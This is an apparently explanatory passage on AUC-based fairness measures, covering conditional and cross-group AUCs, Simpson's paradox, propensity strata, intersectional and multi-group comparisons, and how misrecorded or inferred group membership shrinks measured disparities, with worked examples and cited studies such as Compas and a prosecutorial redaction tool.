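Recent studies have also measured how well model-generated text reveals a protected attribute, by training a classifier to guess each person's group and reporting the AUC of its guesses. Ferrara uses a similar test to check predictions for demographic parity. Unlike the attribute AUC of a score, this AUC has no direction, so a high value shows that group membership is detectable but not whether either group is worse off.

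California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built a redaction tool for this purpose and evaluated it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). Prosecutors used the tool in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It uses a language model and also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which the state does not require.

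For the evaluation, Walia and colleagues collected 1,445 reports from 36 states that recorded the race of a single arrested person. A second language model rated each kind of racial clue in each report, such as names, addresses or clothing. The researchers then trained logistic regressions on these ratings to predict whether the person was non-white. To simulate redaction, they left out the ratings for the clues that redaction should remove. They compared people only within the same county, because a prosecutor already knows where the case comes from.

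| Information available | AUC for race | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 | 0.722 to 0.866 |
| After redaction under state rules | 0.702 | 0.659 to 0.726 |
| After redaction by the tool | 0.627 | 0.579 to 0.664 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501 to 0.587 |

The last row is a better benchmark than 0.5 because a prosecutor needs to know the alleged offence. The AUC under the state rules is 0.173 above that benchmark, and the tool removes about 43% of this excess.

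These figures assume perfect redaction, because the regressions did not use the redacted text. In a separate test, the tool missed at least one item it should have removed in 6.7% of reports. Walia and colleagues also gave another kind of classifier a numerical summary of the full text, and its AUC was 0.673, compared with 0.821 from the ratings. An auditor who had tried only that classifier would have underestimated how much the reports reveal. Experienced prosecutors might guess better or worse than either classifier.

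### Gender in anonymised résumés

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had more control over what differed between the groups. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with the same 40 names, so qualifications could not explain any difference between the groups. Half the names were male and half female, and half were German and half Turkish. Several language models, none among today's most capable, wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations.

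The researchers then removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. They trained a classifier on word frequencies in the résumés from 80% of the profiles, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different splits.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
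| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

Much of the difference came from a few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often in résumés with female names. In résumés with male names, GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* more often, and Gemini used *Profi* more often. Merging *Fachmann* with its feminine form did not remove this difference, because the merged word was still distinct from *Fachkraft*.

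The ethnicity results are weaker evidence of anonymity than the gender results are of leakage. The classifier used only single words, so it could have missed patterns in phrasing, and a larger Qwen model reached 0.579 for ethnicity. Leininger and colleagues point out that recoverable gender does not prove discriminatory hiring. A résumé containing *Fachkraft* is at a disadvantage to one containing *Profi* only if a recruiter or a screening model treats it as worse. To test for this, an auditor would have to compute the attribute AUC of the screening scores and check who gets an interview.

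## Comparing people who are alike in qualifications or true outcomes

The attribute AUC compares every member of the comparison group with every member of the protected group, including people with very different jobs, education or credit records. If the groups differ in these ways, the AUC can be 0.5 even when the model treats similar people differently, or well above 0.5 even when it treats them the same. An analyst can guard against both errors by comparing only people who share relevant characteristics, or by accounting for their true labels.

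### An AUC of 0.5 that hides two gaps

*FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example of 125 employees, in which 10 of 50 women and 15 of 75 men have a high income. Both rates are 20%, so the attribute AUC is 0.5. The result changes when the employees are split by sector.

| Sector | Women with a high income | Men with a high income | Gap (men minus women) | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
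| Both | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Public | 9 of 29 (31%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Private | 1 of 21 (5%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Women are 22 points ahead in the public sector and 24 points behind in the private sector. In the public sector, the woman has the higher income in 270 pairs and the man in 60, which puts women ahead by 210 pairs. Men are ahead by the same number in the private sector, where the man has the higher income in 240 pairs and the woman in 30, so the two gaps cancel.

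Opposite gaps can cancel completely. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, a second 2018 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, constructs data in which only the protected group gets the good outcome in one half and only the comparison group gets it in the other. The AUCs of the two halves are 0 and 1, but the overall gap is zero.

### Gaps that shrink or reverse

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a fictitious university with two programmes. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science. Of 1,000 men, 200 apply to medicine and 800 to computer science. Medicine accepts 20% of each sex and computer science accepts 40%. Overall, the university accepts 24% of the women and 36% of the men, so the attribute AUC is 0.56, but within each programme it is 0.50. The gap between the overall AUC and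 0.50 comes entirely from the 68% of pairs in which the man and the woman applied to different programmes.

They compare this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, so the attribute AUC was about 0.545. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder for anyone to enter, and an analysis by department found a small but statistically significant bias in their favour.

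The overall AUC can even suggest an advantage for the wrong group. Suppose medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men, so the acceptance rate for women is 10 percentage points lower in both. If 90% of the men but only 10% of the women apply to medicine, the university accepts 27% of the men and 33% of the women. The overall AUC is then 0.47, which suggests that women have the advantage, but the AUC within each programme is 0.55, which suggests that men do. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Žliobaitė and colleagues also found it in their simulations.

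### How to compute a conditional AUC

A conditional AUC is the attribute AUC computed only among people who are alike in some stated respect. Žliobaitė recommends this general approach for every absolute measure: divide the population into segments with similar qualifications, then measure within each segment. For the AUC, the steps are:

1. Choose the factors that could justify a difference in outcomes, such as education or the programme applied to, before seeing the results.
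2. Put people with the same values of those factors into the same group, called a stratum.
3. Compute the attribute AUC within each stratum, with the number of people from each group and a confidence interval.
4. Report all of these AUCs, or combine them into one number and state the weights.

A single combined AUC is convenient, but its value depends on the weights. The next table combines the two sectors' AUCs, 0.39 and 0.62, in five ways.

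| Weight of each sector | Combined AUC |
|---|---|
| Its share of women | 0.486 |
| Its share of all same-sector pairs of a man and a woman | 0.500 |
| The average of its share of women and its share of men | 0.502 |
| Its share of all employees | 0.506 |
| Its share of men | 0.518 |

All five choices are defensible. Weighting by pairs gives the probability that the man is ahead in a random same-sector pair, with ties counted as half. Weighting by women describes the average woman's situation. *FairMod* weights by the number of people. But all five numbers are close to 0.5 and hide the same two gaps, so the analyst should report each stratum's AUC separately whenever there are few enough strata to list.

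Splitting the data also makes each AUC less precise. In the sector example, the 95% intervals run from 0.29 to 0.49 for the public sector and from 0.54 to 0.70 for the private sector. If the same number of people were split into ten sectors, most intervals would include 0.5. A stratum that contains only one of the groups has no pairs to compare, so the report should also include the number of people excluded for this reason.

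### Explained and unexplained differences

For yes/no decisions, Žliobaitė and colleagues split the approval gap into a part that a chosen factor explains and a part that it does not. Kamiran developed the method further with the same co-authors in 2013. The explained part is the gap that would remain if each stratum accepted both groups at the same rate. They set that rate to the average of the two groups' actual rates:

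$$\text{explained gap} = \sum_i (q_i^c - q_i^p)\,\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}$$

Here $q_i^c$ and $q_i^p$ are the shares of the comparison group and the protected group that belong to stratum $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two groups' approval rates in that stratum.

In the earlier example, the university accepts 15% of women and 25% of men in medicine, and 35% of women and 45% of men in computer science. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men again apply to medicine, it accepts 19% of all the women and 41% of all the men, a gap of 22 points. Averaging the women's and men's rates gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At these rates, it would accept 24% of the women and 36% of the men, so the choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap and leaves 10 unexplained.

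Subtracting the explained part from the whole gap and rearranging gives

$$\text{unexplained gap} = \sum_i \frac{q_i^c+q_i^p}{2}\,(a_i-b_i)$$

This is an average of the gaps within the strata, using the third set of weights in the table above. Halving this average and adding 0.5 therefore gives a conditional AUC. In the university example, the overall AUC is 0.61 and the conditional AUC is 0.55.

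An analyst might instead use each programme's actual acceptance rate, which is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. The explained part would rise to 15.6 points and the unexplained part would fall to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because the bias against women lowers the overall rate in programmes that many women choose. Medicine then looks more selective than it is, so the calculation counts part of the discrimination as explained.

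### Propensity strata

Splitting people by ten yes/no factors produces 1,024 strata, many with only one or two people. Calders and colleagues therefore grouped people by propensity score, their estimated chance of belonging to the protected group given the chosen factors. The method comes from medical research, where the score estimates a patient's chance of getting a treatment.

According to Žliobaitė, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs and split the scores into five ranges. They then treated each range as a separate data set and applied the usual measures to it. They did not combine the results, though Žliobaitė notes that the formula for the unexplained gap could be used to combine them.

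The method works because, among people with the same propensity, the chosen factors have the same distribution in both groups, so they can't account for a gap in outcomes. Two individuals with the same propensity may still have little in common, for instance if one has more education and the other more experience. A propensity stratum can therefore be used to compare groups, but not to decide whether a particular woman lost out to a particular man.

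Wide strata weaken the comparison because some of the original difference in qualifications remains within them. In a stratum covering scores from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, members of the protected group will tend to have scores nearer to 0.4. *Convex Fairness Constrained Model* (2020) criticises the 2013 method because a badly chosen number of strata can leave explainable differences inside a stratum. Using more and narrower strata reduces this error but leaves fewer people in each. An analyst should try several numbers of strata and check that the factors are balanced within each stratum.

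*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) uses propensity scores to look for discrimination in records of past decisions, because confounding factors can bias simple comparisons. But propensity scores can correct only for factors in the data. If experience affects pay and the records omit it, the strata will not be balanced on experience.

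### Which factors may explain a difference

In the Adult income data set, Žliobaitė and colleagues found that the attribute "relationship" explained much of the income gap between men and women. But its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely records a person's sex, and a stratum of wives contains almost no men to compare them with. Working hours are a more plausible explanation, since the women in the data worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4.

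Calculation can't determine which of these factors are legitimate. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field, and the survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) also treats it as dependent on the field. Adding every available factor is risky because, as the forum post *fairness in machine learning decisions* points out, a long list of allowed criteria can reveal the protected attribute and make the test nearly meaningless.

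Even a plausible factor may result from discrimination. Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 equally able women, and promotes 50 of the men but only 20 of the women. It gives a bonus to 80% of senior staff and 20% of junior staff, whatever their sex. Half of the men and 32% of the women get a bonus, so the attribute AUC is 0.59. Among people of the same grade it is 0.50. Someone who reports only the 0.50 treats the biased promotions as a legitimate reason for the gap in bonuses.

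Žliobaitė describes belift, a measure from 2014 under which factors correlated with the protected attribute cannot justify a difference. Žliobaitė considers this a limitation because a university could not then have different acceptance rates for medicine and computer science if women were more likely to apply to one of them.

Žliobaitė and colleagues changed the training data so that men and women had equal overall rates of high income, then trained classifiers on it. In the Adult data, the classifiers then predicted high income more often for women than for men with the same marital status, and to a lesser extent than for men of the same age or with the same working hours. In Dutch census data, the correction also overshot among people with the same level of education.

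These results show that equal overall rates and equal rates within strata are different goals, but they do not establish which goal is right. The method also assumes that past decision-makers discriminated directly on sex, not through the explanatory factor. The employer with biased promotions violates that assumption.

An auditor can treat the disputed factor as an outcome and test it too, which is better than choosing a side. In the example, the attribute AUC is 0.65 for promotion and the conditional AUC is 0.50 for bonuses, so the problem is in promotions. If the promotion AUC had also been 0.50, the objection to conditioning on grade would be much weaker.

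### Using the true label instead

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) compare people who have the same true label, which avoids judging individual factors. They argue that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, since a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one group.

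Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified, and the lender approves 50 applicants from each. In the comparison group, it approves the 50 qualified applicants. In the protected group, it approves 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants.

| Applicants | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Qualified | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
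| Unqualified | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

The overall AUC is 0.5 even though a qualified member of the protected group has only half the usual chance of a loan. Favouring unqualified members does not make up for this, because they are different people and may end up worse off if they cannot repay.

Under Hardt and colleagues' definition, a decision satisfies equal opportunity if it approves qualified people at the same rate in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among unqualified people. For a yes/no decision, equal opportunity means a conditional AUC of 0.5 among the qualified, and equalized odds means 0.5 among both the qualified and the unqualified. For a score, equalized odds requires both groups to have the same score distribution at each true label. A conditional AUC of 0.5 does not guarantee this, for the same reason that an overall AUC of 0.5 does not guarantee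 demographic parity.

These comparisons use fewer people. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, stresses that how precisely true positive rates can be compared depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on its total size. If that group has 1,000 patients and 3% have the disease, its true positive rate is calculated from 30 people.

The true label also matters when the overall AUC is not 0.5. In the first section's example, 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, and a model that approves exactly those people has an attribute AUC of 0.60. It approves everyone who would repay, so the conditional AUC among them is 0.5. In general, a perfect yes/no predictor has an attribute AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference in base rates (the share of each group with a favourable true label). To bring the attribute AUC to 0.5, the lender would have to refuse men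 who would repay or approve women who would not. Hardt and colleagues regard this loss of accuracy as the other main flaw of demographic parity.

### Pairwise equal opportunity and cross-group AUC

The same distinction applies to pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues hold the attribute AUC at 0.5 with a constraint called pairwise statistical parity, which ignores the true labels.

Their pairwise equal opportunity uses only pairs in which one person has a better true label than the other, and asks how often the model ranks that person higher. For groups $G$ and $H$, the pairwise accuracy is

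$$A_{G>H} = P\big(f(x) > f(x') \mid y > y',\ x \in G,\ x' \in H\big)$$

where $f$ is the score and $y$ and $y'$ are the true labels of $x$ and $x'$. Pairwise equal opportunity requires the same accuracy for every choice of $G$ and $H$, including pairs from a single group. A weaker version covers only pairs from different groups. In the paper's example of students who prefer cheap restaurants, a ranking must be as likely to place a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one as a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one. The definition also works for labels with many levels, such as ratings.

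*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, by Kallus and Zhou, proposes the same comparison for yes/no labels and calls it xAUC, or cross-group AUC. One xAUC is the probability that a qualified member of the comparison group outscores an unqualified member of the protected group. The other is the same probability with the groups swapped. The difference between them shows which group the ranking errors favour.

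The next table shows the measures for the eight loan applicants from the first section, the two groups of 100, and the perfect predictor with base rates of 80% and 60%. Ties count as half.

| Measure | Eight applicants | Two groups of 100 | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Conditional AUC, qualified people | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Conditional AUC, unqualified people | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
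| Cross-group AUC, qualified person from the comparison group | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cross-group AUC, qualified person from the protected group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy AUC within the comparison group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy AUC within the protected group | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No single row identifies every problem. The accuracy AUCs within each group don't show that the women among the eight applicants are ranked low, but the cross-group AUCs do. The cross-group AUCs don't show the unequal treatment in the two groups of 100, because the lender's mistakes in favour of unqualified people offset its mistakes against qualified people. The attribute AUC flags the perfect predictor as a concern, even though that predictor makes no mistakes.

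Recent papers still use both kinds of comparison. *FairPOT* (2025) adjusts scores to keep the cross-group difference within a chosen tolerance. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains models so that the accuracy AUCs within each group and across groups are all close to the overall accuracy AUC. The first two examples in the table would fail this stricter requirement, and the third would meet it.

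### Recidivism scores

Cross-group AUC is relevant to a dispute about Compas, the commercial tool behind the Compas reoffending data set. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates were unequal for Black and white defendants. The vendor, then called Northpointe, replied that the accuracy AUC was similar for both groups.

Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on data about 6,167 defendants, so their results do not describe the commercial score. They used 50 random splits of the data, each time training on 70% and testing on the rest. A higher score from their model meant a lower predicted risk.

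| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender above Black reoffender | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender above white reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender above white reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender above Black reoffender | 0.813 |

The model was slightly more accurate for Black defendants (first two rows). But for pairs of a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who did, it ranked the two correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. The standard errors of both figures are about 0.02, so chance does not explain the difference. A second training method gave nearly the same values.

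Further comparisons showed that white reoffenders benefited most. The model ranked a random non-reoffender of either race above a Black reoffender in 77% of pairs, but above a white reoffender in only 64%. In one test split, it ranked 15 white reoffenders above nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

The vendor's argument is incomplete because similar accuracy within each race does not show how well the model ranks people of different races against each other. But the cross-group difference does not prove that the model misjudged anyone. Kallus and Zhou caution that when base rates differ, calling the difference unfair assumes that people from both groups should face similar risks of being misranked.

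A small example shows how much base rates can matter. Suppose half of the comparison group has a 90% chance of repaying a loan and half has a 50% chance. In the protected group, half has a 50% chance and half has a 10% chance. Each person's score is their true chance of repaying, so no model could estimate it better. The accuracy AUC is 0.74 in both groups, but the cross-group AUCs are 0.94 and 0.35. Equal opportunity also fails, because at a threshold of 60% the lender approves 64% of the comparison group's repayers and none of the protected group's.

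Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, reverse the comparison to test whether a score undervalues a group. They pair items from different groups that have nearly the same score and compare their true outcomes. If people in the protected group repay loans more often than people in the comparison group with similar scores, the model has ranked the protected group too low. They use only close pairs because averaging over very different cases can hide bias.

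In the example, the groups share only one score, 50%, and half of the people with that score repay in each group, so this test finds no bias. The regression on the Compas data was also well calibrated within each race, meaning that predicted and actual rates agreed. Its difference between groups may therefore come largely from different recorded rates of reoffending. Accuracy alone does not determine whether a court should use such a score.

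### Why accuracy can differ between groups

Many audits test for AUC parity by comparing the accuracy AUC across groups, one of the four measures that *KAISEN* reports. This comparison matters to a hospital that wants to detect disease in both men and women, but it does not show which group gets better outcomes. In data on heart disease, Kallus and Zhou found an accuracy AUC of 0.768 for both women and everyone else, but cross-group AUCs of 0.737 and 0.795.

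Unequal accuracy AUCs are not clear evidence of a fault either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for each group will generally perform better for some groups than others, because their data differ. Suppose half the people in one group each have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half each have a 10% chance, while in another group the chances are 60% and 40%. A score equal to each person's true chance has an accuracy AUC of 0.90 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. No model with the same inputs could separate the people in the second group more clearly, though better inputs might make that possible.

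### What biased labels do

All the measures that use true labels assume the labels are correct, but the labels often come from past human decisions. Žliobaitė and colleagues model such decisions as an honest assessment of qualifications, plus a fixed bonus for men and an equal penalty for women. In one of their simulations, test scores run evenly from 1 to 100 for both sexes and the pass mark is 70, but men gain 5 points and women lose 5. Men therefore need a test score above 65 and women above 75, so 35% of men and 25% of women pass.

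Suppose a model reproduces these decisions exactly. The table shows how it performs if an auditor uses the past decisions as the true labels, and if the auditor instead counts everyone with a test score above 70 as qualified.

| Measure | Past decisions as labels | Test scores as labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Conditional AUC, qualified people | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Conditional AUC, unqualified people | 0.50 | 0.54 |
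| Cross-group AUC, qualified man | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cross-group AUC, qualified woman | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy AUC among men | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy AUC among women | 1.00 | 0.92 |

With the biased labels, every measure that uses labels gives a perfect result. The women who should have passed are labeled unqualified, so refusing them looks correct. Only the attribute AUC, which does not use labels, still shows a difference, and it cannot show whether that difference is justified.

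A conditional AUC based on test scores would reveal the bias. Among applicants with the same score between 66 and 75, the model accepts every man and no woman, so the AUC is 1. At every other score it is 0.5. This fits Žliobaitė and colleagues' observation that bias mostly affects people near the threshold. But if the test itself underrated women, they would be compared with less able men, and the conditional AUC would understate the bias.

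Labels can also be more reliable within groups than across them. Narasimhan and colleagues have seen this when experts rate only the material they know, such as sports videos or cooking shows. Each expert can order items within one category, but comparing items across categories mixes different experts' standards. They suggest requiring equal accuracy only within groups in such cases. If every rater of one group is too harsh by the same amount, the order within that group is still correct, so the group's accuracy AUC is unaffected, but the cross-group AUC is wrong.

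A repayment record is usually a better label than a manager's opinion, but a lender can observe it only for people who got a loan. If the lender wrongly refused many qualified women, those women have no repayment record, and an audit limited to people with known labels will leave them out.

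## Several groups, mixed groups and unreliable group records

The examples so far compare two groups and assume that the auditor knows each person's group. A real audit may cover five ethnic groups and people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, and its group records may be wrong or missing for many applicants.

### Which groups to compare

Žliobaitė lists three ways to apply a two-group measure to more groups. The analyst can compare every pair of groups, each group with everyone else, or each group with one comparison group. With five ethnic groups, these take ten, five and four comparisons respectively.

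Using one comparison group is the simplest way to check whether any minority does worse than the majority, but it can miss a gap between two minorities. Žliobaitė notes that researchers typically compare each group with the most favoured one. But a group of a dozen people can be the most favoured by chance, so it is safer to choose a large comparison group before seeing the results.

A less obvious drawback of comparing each group with everyone else is that the result depends on the sizes of the other groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 20% of group C. If A and C are equally large, the lender approves 40% of the people outside B, so B looks favoured. If A is nine times as large as C, the lender approves 56% of the people outside B, so B looks disadvantaged, even though each group's approval rate is the same as before.

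After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė advises reporting the largest disparity among all the comparisons. The alternative, an average weighted by group size, would let fair treatment of several large groups hide poor treatment of a small one.

However, the largest of several noisy AUCs tends to be too high. With five groups of 200 people and no real differences, the highest of the ten pairwise AUCs averages about 0.55. If the auditor tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 30%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs, each confidence interval then extends 2.81 standard errors either side of the AUC instead of 1.96. If the auditor only compares one group with each of the other four, it extends 2.50.

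The correction is needed for claims that some group is worse off. An auditor who wants to show that every pair lies within a tolerance band doesn't need it, because the model passes only if every pair passes.

### Favoured pair representation

Favoured pair representation, the measure for rankings by Cachel and colleagues, compares each group with everyone else. As a formula, it is

$$\text{favoured pair representation of } G = \frac{\text{pairs won by } G}{|G|\,(n-|G|)}$$

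where $|G|$ is the size of the group and $n$ the number of people in the ranking. A value above 1/2 means that the group is favoured, the reverse of the convention for the attribute AUC.

The denominator includes only pairs that involve the group. With three groups of two people, there are 12 pairs of people from different groups, but each group is in only eight of them. A group that wins half of its pairs wins four and scores 4/8 = 1/2. Dividing by all 12 would give 4/12 = 1/3, so the fair value would change with the number of groups.

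Cachel and colleagues summarise an attribute such as race by the largest difference between any two groups' values, which they call attribute rank parity. With only two groups, this is twice the distance between the attribute AUC and 0.5. Among the eight loan applicants, the men have a value of 0.75 and the women 0.25, so the attribute rank parity is 0.50.

One group can have a value of 1/2 while the others have values far from it. If every member of group A outranks every member of group B, who in turn outranks every member of an equally large group C, the three values are 1, 1/2 and 0. B looks fairly treated, although the attribute AUC between A and B is 1. For this reason, *FairFuse* (Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for ranking committees that plots each group's value separately.

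### When the comparisons form a circle

With three or more groups, there may be no worst-off group at all. Suppose that three equally large groups have these scores, which *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses as the faces of dice:

| Group | Scores | Beats | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5/9 |

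Group A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. An auditor will report that B is behind if they compare it only with A, or ahead if they compare it only with C.

Comparing each group with all three groups pooled removes the circularity. *Success-Odds* (2020) points out that the Kruskal–Wallis test, a version of the Mann–Whitney test for several groups, works this way. In a similar set of dice, each die then comes out exactly even against the pool. Here, too, each group's favoured pair representation is 1/2, which Cachel and colleagues treat as perfect statistical parity. But a lender with a threshold of 7.5 would approve a third of A, a third of B and nobody from C.

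*Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023) collects results on when circles can occur. Yes/no decisions can't produce them, because approval rates can always be ranked. Symmetric distributions, such as normal ones, and distributions that differ only by a shift can't produce them either. In a circle of three groups, at least one AUC must be 0.618 or less, and in a circle of any length, the AUCs can't all exceed 0.75.

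Demler and Demler also found a circle of four treatments in a clinical trial with 25,371 participants. In pairwise comparisons, patients on each treatment tended to outlive those on the next, and patients on the last tended to outlive those on the first. The advantages were very small, so chance may explain the circle. Small differences among several groups in an audit may also be due to chance, but approval rates at the lender's threshold will at least rank the groups in a definite order.

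### Combined groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, but still put Black women at a disadvantage. Suppose the four groups below are the same size.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Black | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The attribute AUC can be 0.5 for sex and 0.5 for race but 0.7 between Black men and Black women. European law calls discrimination on several grounds together "multiple discrimination", and researchers usually call it "intersectional bias", after the work of legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw.

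Cachel and colleagues measure this with intersectional rank parity, the largest difference in favoured pair representation between any two combined groups. In the example, with ties counted as half, the groups approved at 30% score 0.37 and those approved at 70% score 0.63, a difference of 0.27. Comparing the best- and worst-treated groups directly gives an approval gap of 0.40, so comparing each group with everyone else makes the disparity look smaller.

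Checking only the intersectional groups isn't enough either. Suppose both groups of women have a value of 0.45 and both groups of men have 0.55. The intersectional difference is 0.10, but women as a whole have a value of 0.425 and men 0.575, a difference of 0.15. Small disadvantages in the same direction add up when the groups are merged. Cachel and colleagues therefore limit the difference for each attribute as well as for combinations of attributes.

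The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups and 435 pairs. Even if 3,000 applicants were spread evenly, each group would have only 100 people, and the AUC for a pair would have to exceed about 0.66 to be significant after a Bonferroni correction. Comparing each of the other 29 groups with a single reference group lowers that threshold to about 0.63. An auditor with limited data should decide in advance which combinations matter most and say which ones the audit is too small to assess.

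### Age and other numeric attributes

The attribute AUC requires people to be divided into groups, but some protected attributes, such as age, are numeric. Žliobaitė's table of measures lists correlation and mutual information for numeric protected attributes, but not the AUC. The usual workaround is to split people into younger and older groups, but the result then depends on the cutoff age.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in each of three equally large age bands (20–34, 35–49 and 50–64), but only 20% of those aged 65–79.

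| Split at age | Younger approved | Older approved | Attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60% | 47% | 0.57 |
| 50 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 65 | 60% | 20% | 0.70 |

A split at 35 puts the people the lender disfavours in a group with twice as many people it does not disfavour. It also counts a pair aged 34 and 35 as a comparison of young and old, but leaves out a pair aged 35 and 79 because both count as old.

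One way to avoid the split is to measure how often the younger of two randomly drawn people of different ages gets the better outcome, counting ties as half. This extends the AUC to a numeric attribute. Gneiting and Walz took a related approach to numeric labels. They used a "movie" to show the ROC curve for every possible split, and a single curve to average them.

A single age split and an average over all pairs can both miss a disadvantage at both ends of the age range. If the lender approves 40% of applicants in the youngest and oldest bands and 60% in the two middle bands, the AUC is 0.5 with a split at 50, and the younger person in a random pair is as likely to be ahead as behind. A plot of approval rates by age shows the pattern. If the auditor needs AUCs, several age bands are better than two.

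### What wrong records do to the AUC

Applicants sometimes give a false answer or none when asked for their group, and clerks make mistakes recording it. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) notes that people may conceal their group because they fear discrimination.

Let $a$ be the share of the recorded comparison group who really belong to the protected group, and $b$ the share of the recorded protected group who really belong to the comparison group. Assume that within each true group, the errors are unrelated to scores. A random pair from the two recorded groups is then one of the following:

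- Both records are right, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the person recorded in the comparison group is ahead with probability equal to the true AUC.
- Both records are wrong, with probability $ab$, and the probability of being ahead is 1 minus the true AUC.
- One record is wrong, with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$, so both people really belong to the same group and each is ahead half the time.

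Adding these up gives

$$\text{recorded AUC} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)\left(\text{true AUC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this for any two classes in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If 20% of each recorded group actually belongs to the other, the factor is 0.6 and a true AUC of 0.70 becomes 0.62. If $a+b=1$, the records carry no information about group membership and the AUC is 0.5 for any model.

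The shares $a$ and $b$ refer to the recorded groups, and they can be much larger than the error rate. Suppose 10% of applicants belong to the protected group, and membership is recorded wrongly for 10% of the people in each group. Out of 1,000 people, the recorded protected group contains 90 true members and 90 people from the comparison group. Half of the recorded group is wrong, the factor is about 0.49, and an AUC of 0.70 becomes 0.60.

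An auditor who knows $a$ and $b$ can recover the true AUC by dividing the measured AUC's difference from 0.5 by the factor. The auditor must also divide the standard error by it, so when $a$ and $b are both 20%, the audit needs almost three times as many people for the same precision. Lamy and colleagues prove that the approval gap shrinks by the same factor and suggest tightening the tolerance to match. Without this adjustment, poor record-keeping makes an audit easier to pass. With $a$ and $b$ at 20%, a tolerance of 0.02 around 0.5 would become 0.012.

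### Inferred ethnicity

American law generally bars lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often infer it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the applicant belongs to each race. Many analysts then assign each person to the most likely group.

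Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that this shrinks the gap within each area by the same factor of $1-a-b$, even when the probabilities are exactly right, provided that the outcome is unrelated to people's names once their race and location are known. Among Florida voters who had reported their race, assigning everyone to the likeliest group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

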